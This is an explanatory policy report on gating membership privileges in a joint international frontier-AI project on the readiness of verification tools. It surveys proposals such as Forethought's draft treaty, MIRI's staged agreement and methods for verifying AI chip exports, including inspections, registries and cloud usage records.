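# Tying membership privileges in a joint AI project to the readiness of verification technology

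## Joint AI projects, membership tiers and verification

A joint AI project is a programme that several states own or run together to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some designs would admit states in steps, called accession tiers. At each tier, a state would gain more access to the project's computing power, research or finished models, and would take on more obligations in return. But an obligation is worth little if nobody can check it, and much of the technology for checking what a state does with its AI chips is still in development. One way to pace accession is therefore to withhold each privilege until inspectors could deploy the technology that checks the conditions attached to it.

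### An Intelsat for AI

Most proposals for joint projects are general. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty and exact shareholdings, though its author admits that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. It models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. States would pool money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

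The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other governments, including China, could buy in later as non-founding members. Very large companies could also buy in, but without votes. Taiwan is not a founder because leaving it out might make China more likely to join. Votes would be proportional to equity, with 52% for the United States, 15% shared among the other eight founders, up to 23% for later members, and the last 10% set aside for cooperative countries. The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision alone, but deploying a model or releasing it to others would require two-thirds of the vote.

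Members would give up training very large models independently. To train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a training run), they would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to confirm that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change this threshold as algorithms improve. Such restrictions are typical. Forethought observes elsewhere that proposals for international projects generally require all frontier development to happen inside the project.

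A country that stayed out of the project but kept to the same limit and launched no cyberattacks on members would be "in good standing". It could trade in AI products and buy access to the project's models through an interface, with the models staying on the project's machines. It would also receive a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI against its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

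Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. If the engineering allows it, the project would also encrypt its models and split them among the founders, so that unlocking one would require two-thirds of them to agree. Forethought says both safeguards are meant to guard against the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists, so the other members would need to check the largest member too.

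Forethought tentatively prefers this arrangement to an American government project, mainly because it would constrain any single country and so lower the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. The drawbacks are slower decisions and the difficulty of keeping secrets among more actors. Secrecy presumably gets harder with each state the project admits, which is one reason to admit states gradually.

No such project exists. The nearest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab that seven European states and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, the lab starts with more than €1 billion, and the participating countries plan to supply 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years. That would keep about 11,000 chips running continuously. The consortium that will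 serve as its legal body still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start. EFAI says it is committed to open science, so it is unlikely to give members different levels of access to secrets.

Other recent initiatives are looser. The United States and 16 other countries have endorsed a scheme to widen researchers' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a rival design, arguing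 that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could produce frontier models.

### Tiers and privileges

Forethought's classes of country work as tiers, though it does not use that word. A non-member in good standing can send queries to the project's models. A member can also vote and buy frontier chips. A founder also holds a piece of the key to the models. The tiers grant three main privileges, which differ considerably in how easily the project could revoke them.

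Computing power can mean time on the project's own machines or the right to buy advanced chips. The project can end machine time within hours. Chips that a state has bought and installed at home are harder to recover, though they can still be counted, and they need replacements and spare parts.

Shared research covers training methods, code and experimental results, including results about safety. A state that leaves the project keeps whatever its scientists have learned. A state with few chips can do less with that knowledge, so admitting it by mistake does less damage.

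Model weights are the numbers that a training run produces, and for practical purposes they are the model. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model without the developer's permission and can retrain it, perhaps to remove its safeguards. Weights are easy to copy, and nobody can recall the copies. They are also hard to guard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that keeping them from a motivated state may be impossible without government help. Each additional holder would give thieves another target.

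All three privileges come with conditions that need checking. Under the draft treaty, a country in good standing must "verifiably" have stayed below 10^27 FLOP, but members decide whether it has by a two-thirds vote. Whether they vote on evidence or on friendship depends largely on how much anyone can find out about what happens inside another country's data centres.

### What verification has to establish

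Verification means checking that parties to an agreement follow its rules. It does not include deciding how to respond to violations, which is enforcement, or judging whether the rules are good. For example, an inspector might confirm that a model took fewer than 10^27 operations to train without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the verification task, adapting a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. It focuses on tracking computing power because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space. Chips for frontier AI are bulky and expensive, and few manufacturers make them. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

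The process begins with a declaration, in which a state or company reports the large computing clusters it owns and what it ran on them. A state that wants to break the rules then has four options, and Baker and colleagues set verifiers one subgoal to close off each:

- The state can lie about a job, for instance by reporting a permitted training run when the chips in fact trained something else. Verifiers must confirm that declared work was done as claimed.
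- It can report the job truthfully and hope nobody notices that the job broke a rule, say because the training data included prohibited biological sequences. Verifiers must confirm that declared models, data and code have the required properties.
- It can run an extra, unreported job in a data centre that everyone knows about. Verifiers must account for all the large-scale computing in known data centres.
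- It can build a data centre that nobody knows about, or scatter the chips over many small sites. Verifiers must establish that no hidden capacity of this kind exists.

If all four claims hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place. If one fails, success on the other three does not help much, because a sensible state would cheat where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would catch each of the first three kinds of violation 90% of the time but would find a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. A state that wanted to cheat would build the hidden data centre, so the regime's overall chance of catching it would be about 20%. Baker and colleagues note that a state could also cheat a little in several places at once, staying under the threshold in each. Setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit would leave some margin for this.

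If one verification subgoal still has no tool, a joint project would gain little by opening a membership tier because an excellent tool had arrived for another. But not every membership condition requires meeting all four subgoals. A state that only has to prove something positive, such as that it ran a particular safety test on a particular model, need not show that it has no secret data centres. Lower tiers could require only narrow claims of this sort.

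The framework covers only "large-scale" computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Frontier training is well above that threshold (developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025), but running a finished model can take far fewer, and it is not clear that a model must run at scale to do harm. This is a particular problem for the weights privilege, because a member that holds the weights could run the model below the threshold. Features built into chips, or devices that read the traffic between them, might eventually let inspectors track small-scale use as well.

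Secrecy is another obstacle. A full declaration would include model weights, training data and code, which are what companies and governments most want to protect, so they would not hand them to a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues propose running the checks inside computers that both sides trust, which would take in a great deal of information but release only a verdict, such as pass or fail. Much of the hard engineering in this field is meant to make that possible, and far less of it would be needed if inspectors could read everything.

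### Ready against whom

Making access depend on a technology's readiness requires a way to measure readiness. The usual measure is the technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-point scale that originated at NASA. At level 1, a technology is little more than an idea with some basic science behind it. By level 4, its components work together in a laboratory. At level 7, a prototype works in the setting where people will use it, and at level 9, the system has been proven in operation. An accession rule could name a level and grant a privilege once the relevant verification tool reached it.

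Verification tools, unlike most technologies, may have to work in settings where someone wants them to fail. A technology readiness level (TRL) given without the setting hides this difference. For example, a sealed power meter that reports a data centre's electricity use might merit a 9 among companies whose worst fault is sloppy record-keeping, but a 4 where the government that owns the building has the engineers, time and motive to open the casing.

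Confidential Computing is a hardware feature, already present in some commercial AI chips, that lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used versions of it in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. It is a working product by ordinary commercial standards, but Baker and colleagues expect current implementations to be hackable, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the feature is unlikely to withstand an attack by a state using all its resources.

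A determined state is harder to verify than a careless company, partly because of its resources and partly because of the law. A company operates under a government that can enter its buildings and question its staff, and its employees can report concerns to a regulator. A state that is hiding something controls the buildings, the police and the regulator, and it can pressure would-be whistleblowers. It may be able to plant a backdoor in a chip before anyone installs it, or tamper with the hardware afterwards. Devices used to verify such a state have to be at least tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces even if nothing prevents it, and inspectors need regular access to look for those traces. Baker and colleagues hold verification to this harder standard. A joint project with members as different as New Zealand and China would face the whole range of verification problems, from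 carelessness to determined evasion.

Experts disagree about how long the harder standard will take to reach. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues say "eventually", and expect that a state could get round the chip-based and device-based methods until research makes substantial progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts on hardware for use between states, and their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

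If a project tied its privileges to this technology, how long applicants waited would depend on which forecast was right. If the optimists are right, an applicant would wait about as long as it might take to negotiate a treaty anyway. An applicant would never get access if the pessimists are right, and would have little reason to keep honouring limits on its own AI programme in the meantime. A project therefore has to decide whether access should wait for the technology and, if so, what to do when the technology is late.

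## How access can be made to wait for a technology

A rule that makes accession wait for a technology combines two conditions that are easy to confuse. The readiness condition is that the verification tool exists and works well enough to rely on. The compliance condition is that the applicant state has passed the check. Suppose a state wants to buy frontier chips, and the project requires location verification, which checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. The readiness condition is met once inspectors have a location check that a government could not easily fool. The compliance condition is met once inspectors confirm that the state's chips are where it declared them.

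An applicant controls its own compliance but has little influence over when the verification technology is ready. If it fails an inspection, it can give inspectors more access, correct its declaration and try again. But American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a policy group at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An applicant could therefore meet every obligation and still be kept out because engineers in a founding state had not finished the technology, or because nobody had paid them to start.

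While a verification tool is unfinished, honest and dishonest applicants alike must wait. Unlike a failed compliance check, a refusal on these grounds is not evidence about the applicant, so it should not suggest guilt. However, a founder could use it as a pretext to exclude an applicant it simply disliked.

### The parts of a readiness condition

A usable readiness condition has nine parts. The table gives an invented example.

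| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | The member may install 20,000 of the project's newest chips at home |
| Claim to check | The chips run finished models and train no new ones |
| Tool | Devices that record the traffic between chips |
| Adversary | The member's own government, working with the data centre's owner |
| Test | Hired attackers spend a year trying to train a model unnoticed, and the tool catches at least 80% of attempts |
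| Certifier | A technical body with staff from founders and applicants |
| Deadline | 1 January 2029 |
| Fallback | The member gets 5,000 chips, with foreign inspectors on site |
| Withdrawal | The project can lock the chips remotely, and a departing member returns them |

Each clause should release a narrow privilege, because a tool good enough to protect computing time may be far from good enough to protect model weights. If a clause released membership as a whole, every applicant would have to wait until the hardest check was ready.

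The claim has to be one that an inspector or an instrument could find to be false. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot verification system, gives examples such as the claim that certain chips run finished models but do no training, or that the model running on them is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. Some tools can check several such claims and others only one, so the choice of claim partly determines how long applicants wait. Small changes in wording matter too. Baker and colleagues note that methods for overseeing large-scale computing could verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a state could break the stricter rule with very little computing.

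A clause that describes the tool by its function is safer than one that names it, because a clause that names a device may still require it after a better one has arrived. A clause could also accept any method that passes the test. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three of them need little new technology: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Nobody knows how well these three would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

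The text should specify the adversary that the technology must withstand, because engineers will otherwise assume an ordinary commercial one. In the cases Baker and colleagues consider, a government could get the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user to collude against the verifier. Several of the computer security experts they interviewed said this was unlike the threats they usually plan for. A project could set an easier standard for applicants it trusts, but it would then have to tell the others that they faced a stricter one.

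For the test, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with development and pilot programmes, then red teaming (in which skilled attackers try to defeat the tool), and finally manufacture. Intelligence agencies could do the red teaming, or it could be run as an international competition. An accession clause has to specify which of these steps releases the privilege, because a prototype that has withstood red teaming may still be years from installation in every data centre that needs one.

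The readiness test also needs a pass mark, which engineering alone cannot set. During negotiations over a nuclear test ban, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and on-site inspections could double as espionage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year while the United States wanted seven, and neither number had come from a technical expert.

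A readiness condition also needs a schedule for repeating the test, because a method that passes once may later fail. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define an "enforcement breaking point", the size of violation below which a method stops working. They report that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms let a state do something dangerous with 2,000 chips, the satellites would no longer be ready, even though they worked as well as before.

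Someone must then certify the result, and the clause must say what happens if nobody does. It can set a deadline after which the parties turn to a fallback if the body has not certified the tool. Legislators can also set dates for manufacturers, as with the Chip Security Act, an American measure on location verification for exported chips. A fallback can be strict or generous. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has a strict one, in which operators switch the chips off where verification cannot give assurance, and inspectors keep confirming that they are off. The same draft has a more generous arrangement, in which inspectors have continuous physical access to chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant functions inside them.

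Withdrawal terms cover both members leaving and the project taking back privileges. Under MIRI's draft, a departing state would give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as kill switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. None of these measures would recover knowledge a member had gained or weights it had copied.

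The project also needs a rule for when someone finds a flaw in a tool it has already certified. It could then no longer verify any member holding the privilege. Suspending them all would punish those that had done nothing wrong, but taking no action would give any cheat among them time to use the flaw.

### How much a check is worth

A simple model shows why the same tool can be good enough for one privilege and useless for another. For a given member and privilege:

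Expected loss = q × H × [(1 − d) + d × R]

Here q is the chance that the member cheats, and H is the harm if it does and nobody stops it. d is the chance that the project detects the cheating in time to withdraw the privilege, and R is the share of the harm that remains after withdrawal. The project suffers all of H if it does not detect the cheating in time, which happens with probability 1 − d, and the share R of H if it does.

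Suppose, for illustration, that q = 0.1, H = 100 in arbitrary units of harm, and d = 0.8. If withdrawal undoes everything (R = 0), the expected loss is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If withdrawal undoes nothing (R = 1), the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 10, the same as with no verification. Machine time is close to the first case, and a usable copy of model weights is close to the second.

| Chance of timely detection (d) | Loss if R = 0 | Loss if R = 0.5 | Loss if R = 1 |
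|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 5.25 | 10 |

The founders can also use the model to set the pass mark for a test. Suppose they will accept an expected loss of at most 4. If R = 0, they need a tool that catches 60% of cheating in time. If R = 0.25, it must catch 80%, and if R = 0.4, it must catch all of it. If R is above 0.4, no detection rate is high enough, so waiting for a better tool helps only if that tool also makes cheating less likely.

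When R = 1, detection helps only by deterring cheating. If a better tool halved how often members cheat, q would fall to 0.05 and the loss to 5. But a member that has already copied the weights loses little when its access to them is cut off, so the deterrent has to be the threat of losing something else it values, such as its chip supply or its trade with the other members.

The words "in time" are important in the definition of d. Nuclear inspections have a similar requirement. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes the core purpose of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections as the timely detection of diverted nuclear material. Detection also has to lead to a decision. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations but the members would vote to act on only two-thirds of those, d is 0.6. MIRI's draft has a weakness of this kind. A suspected state must admit inspectors within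 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has called for the inspection by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself.

The model treats q as fixed, though a member's temptation to cheat depends on d and on what it would gain, and nobody has data from which to estimate q. The model also omits the benefits of admitting a state and the risk of theft from an honest member, which may be the more likely way to lose weights. Finally, it omits the harm that a state might do if it stayed outside and built its own frontier AI, so a founder should compare the expected loss from admission with the expected loss from exclusion, not with zero.

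False alarms are also missing. If 10 of 100 members cheat, a tool that catches 80% of cheaters and wrongly flags 10% of honest members would produce 8 correct accusations and 9 false ones. Members would soon stop believing the tool, and d would fall even if the equipment still worked as designed.

### MIRI's six stages

Appendix C of MIRI's draft treaty gives the most detailed published sequence in which verification technology and commitments advance together. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and it leads to a halt rather than a joint project. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit Forethought proposed for its project, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

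In stage one, the American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and research, make limited declarations of what they find, and begin early research on verification.

Stage two adds secure lines between senior officials and a confidential annual exchange about each side's most consequential AI systems. The exchange covers what the systems do, what hardware they use and where the data centres are, but leaves out weights and algorithms. Each side gives notice of major training runs. Researchers work on viable prototypes of verification tools, and other countries begin voluntary disclosures in the same format. Countries also set up ways to pool resources, so a state can benefit from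 AI without paying for a fully independent programme.

Voluntary steps become commitments in stage three. The two powers lead negotiations on the training ban, moving chips into monitored facilities, and restricting research. They also set up and test protocols for checking what chips are doing. More countries make safety commitments and invest in shared research infrastructure.

The treaty takes effect in stage four. In stage five, the world uses the time gained to work on the problems posed by superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), including how to control it and how to stop a few people from using it to concentrate power. In stage six, the world applies the solutions and builds superintelligence safely.

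Verification thus goes from research to prototypes to tested protocols to everyday use, much like a technology moving up the readiness scale. But the appendix gives no test that a protocol must pass before stage three can end, and names nobody to judge the result. The closest thing to a readiness condition is in the main text, where Scher and colleagues expect better controls inside chips to allow greater use of those chips for safe applications, with fewer inspections. Access would grow as the technology improved, but they do not say by how much or when.

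The two governments have started talking. They agreed to set up an AI dialogue after a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September they agreed to continue it and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A notification system would fit MIRI's second stage. The third stage looks distant. According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), mutually binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably not possible yet, and each country should work on AI safety in parallel.

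### Parts of a ladder

No published proposal seems to set out a full series of privileges, each granted only when a named technology is ready, though several contain parts of one. Forethought's classes of country could serve as the steps, but none of them depends on a tool being ready. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests access to the coalition's computing clusters as a reward for joining, but does not divide that access into steps.

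*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) divides access into three tiers. The first is for learning, and anyone may use its deliberately limited systems anonymously. The second is for research, and users must register. The third covers frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use and whose weights are not available for public download. Access narrows as a system becomes more capable, and it also depends on how safe the system has proved to be. However, the checks on users are compliance conditions, and no tier opens because a verification tool has become available.

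Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of eight proposals for international agreements groups the measures by whether they keep monitored chips from being misused, keep new chips from escaping monitoring, or find hidden chips. The measures include licences, inspections and kill switches, but here too, no category contains a privilege that a state gains when a verification tool is ready. Someone drafting a ladder of privileges would have to combine the tiers from one source with the tests from another, and would find little guidance on who should run the tests.

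### Who certifies that a tool works

Whoever certifies the tools largely decides when applicants get in. The project's own engineers are the obvious candidates. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that such a project include a dedicated verification programme, with a defence contract for Nvidia to speed up work on hardware-enabled mechanisms (functions built into chips, or enclosed with them, that report on or limit how the chips are used). The programme's staff would know the tools better than anyone, but they would be assessing their own work and would answer to the founders, whose privileges become less exclusive with each new member.

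National AI institutes could also certify the technology. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with such institutes build technical capacity for verification together. An independent body might seem fairer still, and Baker and colleagues expect states to trust a third party more readily not to steal secrets or tamper with equipment. But they warn that it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major power. They are discussing who should carry out inspections, but the same trade-off applies to certification, because a body without good hackers could easily approve a tool that a good hacker would break.

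Rivals have reason to distrust each other's tests, partly because the side that writes a test can write it to suit itself. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong complains that judgements about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model rest mainly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. A Chinese applicant would presumably say the same of a readiness test written in Washington. China may also have trouble running its own test because, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI.

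Another reason is that a tester may not disclose what it finds. Intelligence agencies would make excellent red teams, but an agency that discovered a way to fool a tool might prefer to certify the tool and exploit the flaw later. Cooperation could also give one side a chance to plant backdoors in infrastructure that the two develop together, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They nevertheless consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint work.

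*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem directly. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western researchers together, published the paper on 24 November 2026. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could advance "mutually trusted R&D" on the tools. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research, more testing and the involvement of governments and industry.

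Joint research is attractive because neither side has to trust the other's certificate. If Chinese and American engineers build a prototype together and both try to break it, each government can ask its own people whether it works. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with their Joint Verification Experiments, which Amodo cites as an inspiration for AI. Joint research may also be easier to start than official cooperation. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes research ties between the two countries that continued and even intensified while their governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement.

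Researchers have already proposed some practical methods. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer to see whether they match the published design. A verifier could also run the same computation on devices from different suppliers, since a backdoor in one device would make the results differ unless the suppliers had coordinated. Designers could publish part of a verification tool for everyone to attack and keep the rest secret, so that a cheater could never be sure of having beaten all of it.

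Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates racks of H100 servers as a testbed for verification tools. According to Amodo, a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This independent testing addresses the worry that a developer will hide bad results. It would do less to reassure a rival government, which would want joint testing that included its own red team.

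Joint certification gives each side a veto, because the certifying body needs the consent of both. A founder that wanted to keep an applicant out could keep asking for more tests. The project could instead put the burden of proof on the objector, by treating a tool that passed the agreed test as ready unless someone demonstrated a working attack that the other side could repeat. A government might have to reveal a valuable secret to make its case, but it could not hold up an applicant merely by saying it had doubts.

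## What declarations, inspections and export controls can support now

A joint project that started today would have to check on its members with methods that customs officers, auditors and weapons inspectors already use. Most of the evidence about how well these methods work on AI chips comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions and has tried since then to find out where the chips end up.

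*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put into practice within about a year.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed-camera video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive (setup only) |
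| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal-delay location checks | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of exporters' customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
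| Audits of cloud providers' records | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A method rated high is difficult for any of the expected cheats to evade. A sophisticated cheat could evade one rated medium, and a moderately resourced cheat could defeat a low-rated method alone. Avellar and Grunewald made these ratings for American export enforcement, using their own judgement rather than tests. The cheats they considered include well-resourced buyers with links to a state. A joint project might face the state itself, so some of the high ratings would probably drop to medium.

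They also set a modest goal, counting a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive. That is sensible for reducing smuggling but offers less assurance when a project is about to hand over something it cannot take back.

### Declarations and paper trails

Nearly every verification method starts from a declaration. For chips, this is a list of serial numbers and locations that inspectors can compare with what they find. The list proves nothing on its own, but without it an inspector who counts 9,000 chips in a hall cannot tell whether 1,000 are missing.

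BIS often lacks this baseline because its licence applications and export filings record the total number of chips a buyer has received, not how many are in a particular building now. Its general record-keeping rules also do not require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry of serial numbers and owners, though they doubt that every foreign government would help track resales.

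A registry would be easier to build for new chips than for old ones, because few factories make chips and each chip could be recorded before it was sold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour having inspectors locate chips once, either at the factory or through declarations and visits, and then monitor them. They expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. A registry cannot account for chips that disappeared before it opened.

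An auditor can trace chips after they leave the factory by comparing the export licence, invoice, carrier's tracking data and warehouse receipts for a random sample. If 1,000 servers left port and the warehouse receipts show 900, someone has to explain the difference. But a chip may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and the resellers include many small firms around the world. Smugglers can also forge the documents. Avellar and Grunewald think these checks would mainly show whether American companies were selling directly to prohibited customers. An American seller is generally not responsible for what a reseller does unless the seller knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips, although it may not deliberately avoid finding out.

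Trade statistics are a cruder check but harder to fake, because two governments compile them separately. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it does not identify a company or a shipment. The method also requires both governments to publish honest figures, which a government breaking a treaty might stop doing.

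### Customer checks and cloud records

Before selling chips, an exporter can run an enhanced check, collecting the buyer's legal name, owners, directors, addresses and intended use, and comparing them with government lists of restricted companies. Software can then search corporate filings for hidden links. Ownership matters because BIS considers more than the buyer's address. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is.

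These checks depend on the quality of the data behind them, and a well-hidden owner may not appear in any filing. They also end at the sale, so they do not cover what the buyer does afterwards. Auditors could review whether exporters had done their checks properly, but an exporter trying to avoid scrutiny might not report that a customer had become large enough to require a check. Comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business would catch a small biology laboratory that ordered a surprising number of chips, but would probably miss a front company with a more plausible business.

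Customer checks would be more useful for vetting the companies and universities with which a member shared its access than for vetting an applicant state. The checks help establish who owns a customer, and a joint project would learn little from that about a government.

Cloud providers have better information about what happens after a sale, because they meter usage in order to bill for it. An auditor could use the provider's logs to estimate how much computing each customer had done:

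Computing used (FLOP) = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would do about 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs. At the same utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP. If nobody has measured utilisation, the auditor has to assume a figure. Assuming 30% when the chips ran at 60% would halve the estimate, which might hide a narrow breach but not a run ten times over the limit.

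The logs show how much computing a customer used, but usually not what it was for. A customer could also split a job across several providers, each of which would see only part of it. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports on a discussion of this problem among experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Several noted that if someone could split a job across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. The lower threshold would catch more academics and start-ups doing nothing wrong, and providers would have to compare behaviour across accounts to find the parts of a split job.

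The reliability of cloud records would also depend on who kept them. If members rented time on the project's own machines, the project could record their usage itself, but logs from a data centre run by a member's government would only be another declaration by that member.

### Visits, cameras and returned chips

On-site inspection is the most familiar method, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it both effective and invasive. The operator sends its inventory and a map of the racks in advance. Inspectors visit, check serial numbers, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies.

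Inspectors can check a random sample of the listed chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips on a list are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the list has 10,000 entries or 100,000. If 10% are missing, a sample of 30 gives about the same chance. This assumes that the inspectors choose the sample themselves and can tell a real chip from a fake.

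In a 2026 New York indictment summarised by Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China and of using non-working replicas to deceive an inspection. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the House of Representatives cites an earlier press investigation of smugglers who used a similar trick after receiving notice of an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people they meet and test whether the equipment works. A stronger check would use the cryptographic key inside a running chip to confirm the chip's identity, but this takes more time. Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for inspections therefore seems to apply to careful ones, which may not be the kind that operators have usually faced.

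Inspectors can only visit places they know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to consider a much wider range of information about each state.

Inspecting a data centre by video costs less than sending an auditor there. Operators can install fixed cameras, as the IAEA does around nuclear material, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. AI can generate convincing video of a data centre, but an auditor can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can carry a cryptographic certificate that identifies the device, and each can be placed in view of another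 so that tampering is recorded. The IAEA's tamper-proof cameras are not commercially available, which would slow a project that wanted them in every data centre.

Under a random return scheme, inspectors could also select chips by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to fetch a chip from another country in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056), so the scheme would not disrupt them much, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a forgery.

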